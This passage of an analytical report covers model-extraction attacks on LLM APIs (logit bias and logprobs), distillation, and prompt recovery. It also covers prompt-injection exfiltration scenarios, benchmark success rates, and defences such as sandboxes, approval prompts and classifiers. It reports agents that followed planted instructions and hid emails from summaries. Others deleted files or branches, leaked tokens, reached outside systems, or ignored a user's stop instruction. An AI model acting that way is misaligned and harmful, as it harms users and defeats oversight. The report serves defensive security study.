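where z stands for the original logits, y for the logprobs the API returns after the caller adds a bias of B to token i, and R for a reference token without a bias, here "cat". With five logprobs per request, one goes to the reference token and the other four reveal new scores. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 requests per prompt.

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try this on five of its models, and confirmed that the sizes they found were correct.

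| OpenAI model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the whole last layer only from ada and babbage, for $16 in total. They estimated the cost for the other three models but did not extract the layer, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models.

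Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same leak at about the same time, did publish an estimate. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They guessed that the model's width, h, was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and faulty outputs would push the measured number up. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, though GPT-3.5 Turbo could have many more if it uses only some of them for each token, as some designs do. A competitor could therefore learn roughly how large a model was, which OpenAI wanted to keep secret.

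The attack takes fewer queries with logprobs, but it also works without them. When the temperature setting is 0, an API always returns the token with the highest logit. A caller can raise the bias on "fish" until "fish" replaces "cat" in the answer. The switch happens when the bias passes 2, so the logit for "cat" must be 2 higher than the logit for "fish". The caller finds the switching point by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie.

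Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of each method for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and five logprobs returned per request.

| Method | Requests per full output | Cost of mapping the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias without logprobs | 800,000 | $16,384 |
| Logit bias with logprobs, fastest version | 20,000 | $410 |
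| The same, protected against rounding errors | 25,000 | $512 |
| The same, for an API that answers inconsistently | 133,000 | $2,724 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for OpenAI, since its API gave slightly different answers to the same request. The first row seems to use a base-10 logarithm by mistake. A search that halves the range each time needs a base-2 logarithm, which gives about 2.7 million requests per output and a total of $54,000. Carlini and colleagues developed a search that adjusts many tokens at once and needs only 3.7 requests per logit, which would cost about $7,600 at Finlayson's prices.

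Carlini and colleagues conclude that having logprobs as well as logit bias makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Their request counts, 0.25 per logit with logprobs and 3.7 without, suggest a factor of about 15. Hiding logprobs while keeping logit bias therefore makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a company that trains competing models could afford the higher price.

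Once somebody has mapped the space of possible outputs, Finlayson and colleagues' method needs only about 800 requests, instead of 20,000, to reconstruct each new output. Anyone with the map could publish it for others to reuse until the provider changed the model's last layer.

### What OpenAI changed in 2024, and what it left open

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI kept both the logit bias and logprobs parameters but stopped logit bias from affecting the returned logprobs. Customers noticed in early March 2024. A user in *Logit_bias does not work now* found that a bias still influenced which token the model produced but didn't change the reported logprobs. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another user reported that the API now returned the top 20 tokens, up from five. Google also changed its API, but Carlini and colleagues don't describe how.

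OpenAI seems to have responded to the attack by making logprobs less dangerous and offering more of them. This could be safe because, by a rough count, each new prompt gives the attacker 20 numbers but also adds a hidden state with thousands of unknown ones. Without a way to bring other tokens into the top 20, the attacker has more unknowns left to solve for after every request.

The slower attack still worked, because a bias could change which token the model chose. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the attack's cost to deter people. By then, though, logprobs were very little help in stealing parameters. OpenAI has since removed logprobs from its newest models, but this attack is a weak reason for doing so.

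There may be a better security reason for removing the other parameters that OpenAI dropped at the same time. Carlini and colleagues warned that temperature and limits on which tokens the model may draw could also leak logits, even though neither returns any probabilities. For example, top_p restricts the draw to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. In the "She fed the" example, "cat" has a probability of 0.67, so the model always produces "cat" when top_p is 0.6 but sometimes produces "dog" when it is 0.7. A caller who finds the value at which "dog" begins to appear has measured the probability of "cat". A provider that wanted to hide its logits would therefore have reason to remove temperature and top_p too, although OpenAI hasn't said that this was its reason.

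### Copying abilities from text and from probabilities

In distillation, a copier trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. Logprobs could speed this up, as O'Reilly's article on model APIs argued, because they show the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives as well as which token it chose.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, tested how much a student can learn from each kind of output. They took Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, and trained it on school maths problems until its accuracy rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. This was the private skill for the students to copy. Each student started from the original model, and they scored it by

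share recovered = (student − original) / (teacher − original).

A student with 24.3% accuracy would have recovered half the skill. A similar test used programming problems, on which the teacher had improved from 2.0% to 29.0%.

| What the student learned from | Maths accuracy | Maths skill recovered | Code skill recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no teacher | 7.4% | 8.4% | – |
| Top-K logprobs | 8.8% | 11.8% | 46.3% |
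| All logits | 26.9% | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| The teacher's written answers | 43.0% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Written answers and logits | 45.7% | 102.6% | – |

In maths, the student trained on top-K logprobs did barely better than one with no teacher, while training on just 2,000 written answers recovered almost all of the skill. On the programming problems, probabilities were more useful, but training on every logit worked no better than training on the top few, and training on text recovered all of the skill.

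Training on the teacher's text probably worked so much better in maths because a solution takes many steps. The students trained on probabilities were given the teacher's predictions for the next token at positions in the prompt, but never a solution it had generated. A caller could get around this by requesting one token, adding it to the prompt and repeating the process. Nie and colleagues point out that this amounts to generating the answer.

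This set-up limits what the result means for an API, because a customer who requests logprobs normally gets the text as well. A provider therefore needs to know how much logprobs add to text, and the only evidence here is the rise from 96.1% to 102.6%. Results varied by about 2.5 points between training runs, and the student with both kinds of data had also trained on extra ordinary text. More importantly, written answers alone already recovered nearly everything, which left little room for improvement. Logprobs might let a copier get the same result from fewer answers, as O'Reilly's article suggests, but this experiment didn't test that.

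Nie and colleagues also calculated how much a top-K response leaves unknown. Suppose an API shows only the logits of the top K tokens, out of a vocabulary of V. No hidden token can score higher than the lowest visible one, whose logit is τ. If Z is the sum of exp(logit) over the visible tokens, the greatest possible disagreement between two distributions that fit the response is

U = (V − K) · exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K) · exp(τ)).

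Disagreement here means the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same group of tokens. In the "She fed the" example with K = 2, Z is 10.11 and exp(τ) is 2.72, so U is 2.72 / 12.83, or about 0.21. "Fish" could have any probability from 0 to 0.21. For the maths teacher, which has a vocabulary of almost 152,000 tokens, U averaged 0.91 with K = 20, so in the worst case nearly all of the distribution was uncertain.

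But an API that returns logprobs gives the caller more information than one that returns raw logits. The caller can subtract the sum of the visible probabilities from 1 to get the total probability of the hidden tokens, which averaged only 0.18 for the maths teacher. The 0.91 figure therefore greatly overstates how much a top-20 limit protects a model on an API like OpenAI's.

A student can also match the teacher's probabilities closely and still lack most of its skill. One student learned from all the logits on ordinary text and closed 97% of the gap between its distribution and the teacher's, but recovered only 15% of the maths skill. Another learned from top-K logprobs on the same text and recovered 28% of the skill, though it ended up further from the teacher's distribution than a student trained without a teacher. Nie and colleagues suggest that the second student kept the teacher's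 most likely token while distorting the rest. Whatever the explanation, a provider can't judge the risk of distillation from how much of the distribution it hides.

These results come from one very small model, with three training runs per method and two narrow skills. The teacher and student also shared the same starting point and vocabulary, which makes probabilities easier to use. When Nie and colleagues tried a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters and a student with 0.6 billion, top-K logprobs no longer brought the student's distribution closer to the teacher's than training without a teacher did. Someone copying a closed model would usually face a mismatch at least that large. The 96% also doesn't mean that text would transfer 96% of a frontier model's abilities, since a small student wouldn't have the capacity for them.

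### What hiding text does to distillation

If a student model can learn most of a teacher's skill from its text, a provider might try to protect that text. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of doing this, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. With no defence, the student scored 67.8% on a set of competition maths problems after training on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts.

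Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't help. Even with the heaviest paraphrasing, the student scored 69.4%. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones made the student somewhat worse at conversation but hardly affected its maths or code, and it would also mean giving honest customers false answers. Only removing the reasoning from the answers had a large effect. It cut the student's maths score to 31.4% but didn't reduce its programming score, perhaps because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning.

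This suggests that hiding reasoning traces protects maths skills better than hiding logprobs, but the comparison is uncertain. Jiang chose a student model that was already capable, so some of the 67.8% may have come from its earlier training. Training on bare answers may also have damaged a skill it already had, which would explain part of the fall to 31.4%. An attacker who noticed this could stop using those answers. Removing all the working also hurts customers who want to check an answer far more than hiding the reasoning trace does.

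People have successfully copied models from their text outputs for years. Jiang cites Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, three 2023 projects that trained small open models on answers from proprietary ones. Anthropic reportedly disclosed a much larger distillation campaign, in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If O'Reilly's article is right that Anthropic has never offered token probabilities, the people behind those accounts must have worked from text. Withholding the probabilities may have forced them to collect more text, but evidently didn't make the effort pointless.

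### Recovering a hidden prompt

A developer's hidden system message may contain business rules, private data or wording that took months to refine. The model's token probabilities depend on everything in its prompt, so they contain some information about the hidden message.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a model to guess a prompt from the logprobs of the answer. To get training data, they gave two million known prompts to a target model, such as Llama 2 Chat, and recorded its logprobs for each of the first 16 or 32 tokens of its answer. Using logprobs from several tokens helps because a model often returns to different parts of its instructions later in the answer.

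They could do this at a reasonable cost because the logits are low-rank. A sample with slightly more scores than the hidden state has dimensions contains all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that an attacker would need about 4,600 scores per step, while an earlier method needed all 100,277.

The table shows how often each method recovered a prompt to Llama 2 Chat word for word.

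| Hidden prompt | From text alone | Best earlier method using logprobs | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 21% | 23% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 8% | 60% |
| Conversational requests | 1% | 7% | 13% |

The new method did worse on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, scoring 33%, 22% and 5%. Nazir and colleagues think this model is less likely to repeat its prompt because its safety training was more thorough.

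They also tested system messages, which developers have most reason to protect, and found them much harder to recover. On one collection, the method's guesses scored 38 out of 100 for overlap with the real message, compared with 25 for a method that used only text. On messages from custom versions of ChatGPT, the scores were 34 and 32, too small a difference to show which method was better. Adapting the method to each collection with 50 examples raised its scores to 51 and 44. A competitor could use it to learn the subject of a system message, and perhaps some of its rules, but probably not its exact wording.

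Most users have far less access than this takes. Someone using a chat app sees only text. An attacker using an API that accepts logit bias could measure the scores one at a time, as in the attack on the last layer, and would need about 74,000 scores for 16 steps. At the best rates Carlini and colleagues achieved, collecting them would take about 18,000 requests if logit bias affects the logprobs, and about 270,000 if it doesn't. That many requests would be easy to notice, even if each cost very little.

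Training the guessing model would be much harder, because collecting the same scores for two million prompts would take between 37 billion and 540 billion requests. An attacker might manage with fewer prompts, or train on an open-weight model and apply the result to a closed one. But the second approach worked badly when Nazir and colleagues moved their method from Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, where it scored 38 for overlap, against 61 for the text-only method. So the high success rates apply mainly to models whose logits the attacker can already read freely.

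A model's text output can also reveal its prompt. On the version of Llama 2 without chat training, the best of several simple requests to reveal the prompt recovered more than 60% of prompts exactly. It beat the new method on the code and conversational collections, two of the three used to compare them. Developers shouldn't put passwords in system messages, whether or not the API returns logprobs.

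### Milder defences than removal

Removing logit bias would stop both this way of recovering prompts and the theft of the last layer, while leaving logprobs available. Several narrower changes would preserve some uses of logit bias or limit what logprobs reveal.

| Defence | Effect on theft of the last layer | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logprobs, keep logit bias | 10 to 15 times more expensive | Every use of logprobs |
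| Remove logit bias, keep logprobs | Stops known attacks | Control over tokens |
| Let customers block tokens but not adjust them | Stops the attack if the list is short | Finer adjustments |
| Make logprobs ignore logit bias | 10 to 15 times more expensive | Probabilities among chosen tokens |
| Return one logprob, not five | About 4 times more expensive | Probabilities of the alternatives |
| Add fresh noise to each response | Fails if the attacker can repeat requests | Precision and consistency |
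| Add noise that depends on the prompt | Resisted the attacks tested | Precision and a check on the model's identity |

None of these changes would do much against distillation from text.

A block list would preserve one of the main uses of logit bias, but it would need a length limit if blocking a token also removed it from the logprobs. Without one, a caller could block the top 20 tokens, read the logprobs of the next 20, and repeat this through the whole vocabulary.

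Returning logprobs for fewer tokens gives limited protection. Carlini and colleagues showed that their attack works even if the API returns only the top logprob and the caller can only lower a token's logit by 1. In the "She fed the" example, lowering "fish" changes the logprob of "cat" from −0.408 to −0.349, because "cat" takes a little of the probability that "fish" loses. The caller can calculate from that change that "fish" had a probability of 0.09. The method needs one request per token and is less precise, so rounding the returned logprobs might defeat it, but nobody in these studies tested that. Carlini and colleagues found that storing a model's weights at lower precision made no difference to the attack, but that isn't the same as rounding its outputs.

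Rounding would make little difference to most customers. A company that forwards emails to staff when the model is uncertain about them doesn't need to know whether a probability is 0.98 or 0.9804. Rounding is a less promising defence against the original attack if logit bias still affects the logprobs, because a caller could change the bias in tiny steps and see when the rounded number changes.

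A provider could also limit how many requests with logit bias it accepts for each prompt. The attack needs at least h scores per prompt, so a low enough limit would stop it. But attackers can spread their requests over many accounts. To catch them, the provider would have to compare prompts across all its customers, which Carlini and colleagues consider a significant privacy risk.

Noise has a similar weakness if the provider adds new random noise to each answer. An attacker can repeat a request k times and average the answers, which shrinks the noise by a factor of √k, or about six for 40 repeats. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of noise began to fail at around 40 repeats.

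They propose generating the noise from a secret key and the model's last hidden state. The same prompt then always gets the same noise, so repeating it doesn't help an attacker, while different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Not all noise of this kind is safe. In one test, Boyle and colleagues sorted random numbers into the same order as the logits and found that the sorted numbers alone revealed the size of the hidden state. An attacker who knows only how a model ranks its tokens can therefore learn that size.

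Their preferred version first compresses the logits with a smooth function that keeps their order, then adds the noise. They report that it withstood every attack they tried and kept answer quality high. However, the model draws its tokens from the altered scores, so the defence changes the text even for customers who never request logprobs. The noise would also interfere with the signature that Finlayson and colleagues want customers to use to check which model they are getting, because that signature is the low-rank pattern the noise hides.

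OpenAI's 2024 change avoided this problem because it did not affect the model's answers or its ordinary logprobs. It broke only applications that used the two parameters together. The user who dated the change to 3 March had been giving a few tokens a bias of 100 so that the top logprobs would cover only those tokens. After the change, that user had to look for them in the normal list, where an unlikely token might not appear. A list of 20 tokens instead of five made such omissions less likely.

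## Do restrictive tool defaults prevent harm?

A restrictive tool default can stop an attacker who hides instructions in a web page, because the attacker normally can't change the settings of the people whose assistants read it. This works only if the default covers a permission the attack needs and users leave it in place. Being off by default doesn't keep an interface from a customer who plans to copy a model, because the customer can opt in.

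### How one missing permission breaks an attack

Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare accounting programs. The assistant can open web pages, read the user's documents and send data over the network. One of the pages contains a hidden instruction to find the user's tax return and send it to an outside address. The model follows the instruction, writing one tool call that opens the tax return and another that sends it. The user then receives a good comparison of the programs.

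The theft needs all three permissions, so switching off any one of them prevents it.

| Permission switched off | Effect on the theft | What hidden instructions could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside pages | The instructions never arrive | Reach the model through an email or a downloaded file |
| Reading private files | The assistant can't open the tax return | Send out what the user typed in the conversation |
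| Sending data out | The tax return stays on the computer | Delete files, or distort the comparison |

Which permission to give up depends on the task. An agent comparing accounting programs doesn't need to open the user's tax return, so the user loses nothing by switching off its access to private files. A coding agent has to read the project it is working on, but it can often work without network access.

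Blocking outgoing data is hard because even a tool that seems only to read web pages can send data. An assistant that can open any web address can put private text in the address. File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, while an agent with unrestricted disk access could escape its sandbox and regain network access.

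Many users compromise by letting the agent connect only to approved addresses. Anthropic warns that any setup that permits outgoing traffic can still leak data the agent can read. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), failures along permitted network paths in Anthropic's own products were among the reasons the company revised its designs.

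A leak can happen without an attacker. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to start a project by copying a configuration file from another one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key, which the second request makes public. They saw Claude 4.5 Haiku do this. Copying a file and publishing a project are both ordinary actions, so a fixed rule could prevent the leak only by blocking one of them entirely. A sandbox without network access would block publishing, but Adam and colleagues expect users to disable it quickly because it stops them from working.

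### How often injections succeed

In a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Instructions planted in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions given to the model directly. Planted instructions succeeded 36.8% of the time when the aim was to make an agent take a prohibited action. These percentages can't be shares of all attempts, because only about 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. On a selected set of attacks, ten tries brought the success rate close to 100% for most models.

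*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models weren't reliably safer.

In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. In one, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so a user who read only the summary would not learn about the email. Such concealment makes checking an agent's work afterwards less effective, and 52.3% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues reported doing this.

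Real attackers usually know less than these participants, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a low rate can still produce many victims. A page that succeeds 0.5% of the time hijacks about 50 of every 10,000 agents that read it.

Neither competition shows how much restrictions help. For that, the same attacks have to run against the same agents with and without protection.

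In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system, and 56 attacks on them. The agent could run any shell command inside an isolated container. The attacker's text appeared where an agent would normally look, including file names, settings files and the output of other programs. In one example, a comment in a script told the agent to upload the user's private login key.

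Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when fixed checks did. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average includes small and old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it probably overstates the risk with the best current models. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues compared defences on a subset of cases where attacks usually worked. Adding security instructions to the agent's prompt cut the attacks' success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Classifiers designed to catch unsafe chat messages lowered it only to about 44%, perhaps because a malicious line in a settings file doesn't look much like an unsafe chat message.

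*NetInjectBench* (2026) tested three models on managing computer networks and included a static allowlist, which permits only certain actions and is closer to a restrictive default. For a third test, Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run each of 72 injection scenarios ten times against coding agents. Anthropic published the results when it made auto mode the default.

| Test | Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
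|---|---|---|
| *INFUSE*, difficult subset | None | 58.2% |
| | Chat-safety classifiers | About 44% |
| | Security instructions in the prompt | 14.3% |
| *NetInjectBench* | None | 82.5% |
| | Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% |
| | Marking untrusted text as untrusted | 18.3% |
| | Second pass by a model, without the untrusted material | 10.0% |
| | Static allowlist | 5.0% |
| Trajectory Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.0% |
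| | Auto-review | 5.8% |
| Trajectory Labs, Claude models in Claude Code | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| | Auto mode | 0% |

The three tests used different attacks, so their rates aren't comparable. Within each test, protection helped a lot. In *NetInjectBench*, the allowlist beat every method that relied on a model to recognise the attack.

In the Trajectory Labs test, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of permission mode. Claude without any checks resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Anthropic paid for the test, though Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review before the results were published. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Zero successes in 720 attempts on each model is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, or higher if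 ten runs of one scenario tend to end the same way.

An agent can't send data through a network it can't reach, but it is hard to make sure that its access is fully blocked. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents being tested had reached outside systems, so a network limit is worth having only if someone has checked that it works.

Studies also need to measure how much useful work the protections prevent, and there is much less evidence on this. With safety instructions in the prompt, the agents in *NetInjectBench* still took a useful action in 72.7% of the attack scenarios. *NetInjectBench* warns against judging the allowlist's 5% without looking at how it handled approved changes, since a fixed list may refuse a properly authorised change. In *INFUSE*, the security instructions made some models noticeably worse at their tasks and others only slightly worse. Anthropic's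 account of the Trajectory Labs test gives no figures for legitimate tasks.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Instead of switching a tool off, a provider can have the agent ask the user before each use. This protects users only if they refuse the dangerous requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the company's later figure was 97%. Even careful users could have approval rates this high. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests.

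A better test shows people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. During each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

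Testers also refused very few commands that the classifier allowed. The classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, only six more.

These testers were not protecting their own files or their employer's systems, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers do. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. Even so, these caveats probably don't fully explain why the refusal rate was only 13.6% for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

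People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. A second saw only the actions a reviewing model passed to them, and a third first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

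| | Approve every action | Reviewing model, then user | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The first two groups also let through 94.1% and 96.9% of the necessary actions, so they weren't blocking things at random.

Several differences could explain why these participants refused far more than Anthropic's testers. The participants saw at most 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. More than a third of the actions were unnecessary, so participants who looked for problems would often find them. A coding agent's prompts are typically numerous, technical and harmless.

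In Yan's study, the reviewing model referred all seven unnecessary actions to the user, but users approved 46% of them. When a model refers questionable actions to a person, the protection it provides is therefore limited by that person's judgment.

The third group's results support the case for restrictive defaults less well. Participants could rule out whole categories of action in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Only the difference between this group and the first remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, and some participants in the third group were not randomly assigned.

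Developers describe a similar mixture of care and habit. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that developers may be less careful than they say.

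### Why prompts wear people out

A developer who skims approval prompts may be making a reasonable choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and that approving it would cost $2,000. Approving a prompt unread then costs 20 cents on average. Reading one carefully for 20 seconds costs about 33 cents if the developer's time is worth $60 an hour, so careful reading costs more than it saves. But the few users who get a dangerous prompt have no warning that it is different.

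A sandbox changes this calculation because the agent asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. If all the removed prompts were harmless, the dangerous prompt in the example would be one in 1,600 instead of one in 10,000. Approving a prompt unread would then cost $1.25 on average, so it would be worth reading. A user would also get about six times as much work done before reaching the 50th prompt, by which point Anthropic's testers were refusing almost nothing.

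The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits. Whenever a program tries to open a file or contact a server, the sandbox checks the request against the same rules. Anthropic's version also covers any script or other program that the agent's command starts. A person who approves a command may not know what it will start. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

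A sandbox works even when its user isn't paying attention, but the user may tire of its restrictions. Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A user who keeps hitting a limit can loosen it or switch the sandbox off, and that change may apply to every later task. A mistaken approval at a prompt lets through one action, but a disabled sandbox gives no protection until someone turns it back on.

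### What users do as they gain experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often than beginners do, so at least some of them have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work. The comparison doesn't show that experience causes the change, because people who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it early.

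At the time of that study, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. Many people therefore moved away from a restrictive default, whereas the Google users had left two-step verification at its default, off, for years. This is probably because approval prompts, unlike an unused security setting, interrupt users and remind them of the default every few minutes.

Some users who loosened their settings regretted it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the reported cases, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with those 80, a prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

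These reports don't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions ran that way without trouble. They also don't show that a permissive default harmed many people, because users had themselves turned on the "YOLO mode" behind these cases. The other 185 reports didn't involve user review, so better prompts alone wouldn't have prevented most of the damage.

Anthropic's internal incident log describes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a live database. All three incidents appear to have involved systems beyond the engineer's own machine. An agent with no network access probably could not have done any of this, but it also could not have published finished work.

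Telling an agent to be careful is no substitute for such a limit. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforced it. If the agent had been allowed to read her email but not delete it, the same mistake would have been harmless.

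### Four ways to limit a tool

These results come from different tests, so they allow only a rough comparison of removing a tool, asking about each action, confining the tool to a sandbox and having a model review what it does.

| Design | Harmful actions stopped | Interruptions | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool absent | All that need the tool | None, but some tasks become impossible | The user switches the tool on |
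| Approval for each action | 13.6% of dangerous commands (Anthropic); 59.6% of unnecessary actions (Yan) | One per action | The user approves without reading |
| Sandbox with free movement inside | All that need to cross a working limit; none inside it | 84% fewer prompts in Anthropic's internal use | The limits are too wide, or don't cover every tool |
| Automatic reviewer | 89% of the same dangerous commands; 83% of real excessive actions (Anthropic) | Wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions | The reviewer misjudges what the user allowed |

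Removing a tool gives the most reliable protection and doesn't require users to be attentive. But if people need the tool every day, the main effect of removing it is that they learn how to turn it back on.

Requiring approval for each action interrupts people the most, and it stopped the least in Anthropic's experiment. It is more likely to work when requests are rare and describe consequences in plain language, as they did in Yan's study.

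A sandbox protects only what lies outside it. An agent can still delete the project it is working on, so backups and version control matter even when the sandbox works. The built-in sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code don't cover tools connected through MCP, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code's own file tools also run outside its sandbox. To confine Claude Code's file tools and MCP tools, the user has to run the entire program in a container or virtual machine.

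The automatic reviewer uses one language model to control another, so hidden instructions might fool both. Anthropic tries to prevent this by giving the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The reviewer doesn't receive the web page that may have misled the agent, or the agent's explanation of why an action is safe. A separate probe checks incoming material and warns the agent if something looks like a prompt injection.

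Most actions, including reading files and editing files within the project, skip the classifier. The rest go through a quick check that is deliberately too strict and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. Anything it flags gets a slower review in which the model reasons before deciding. This reduces wrongful blocks to 0.4% but also lets through more actions that should have been stopped.

The complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let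 it overwrite the project's history.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, found further gaps in the classifier by attacking it with artificial examples. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's environment, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Part of this improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the company hadn't simply fixed the examples it was given.

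Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each, and because a model graded the harm.

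Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who actually read every request, but it is a large improvement for people who would otherwise bypass all checks. The same default can make some users safer and others less safe. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the careful readers are a small minority.

Combining designs works better than choosing one. If hidden instructions misled an agent in 5% of cases and a reviewer independently missed 7% of the resulting actions, the actions would get through in about 0.35% of cases. A sandbox with the network off would also stop any of the missed actions that needed to send data out. Codex combines a sandbox with an opt-in reviewer for requests to act outside it. Claude Code's auto mode also reviews many actions inside the project, but users have to turn on its sandbox.

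People could then focus on fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the quality of the plan rather than its safety, but they show that people read plans. A provider could use the plan review to ask for the permissions a task needs, such as network access to one named site, and leave everything else off until the task is finished.

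## What internal-state readouts give an auditor and what they leak

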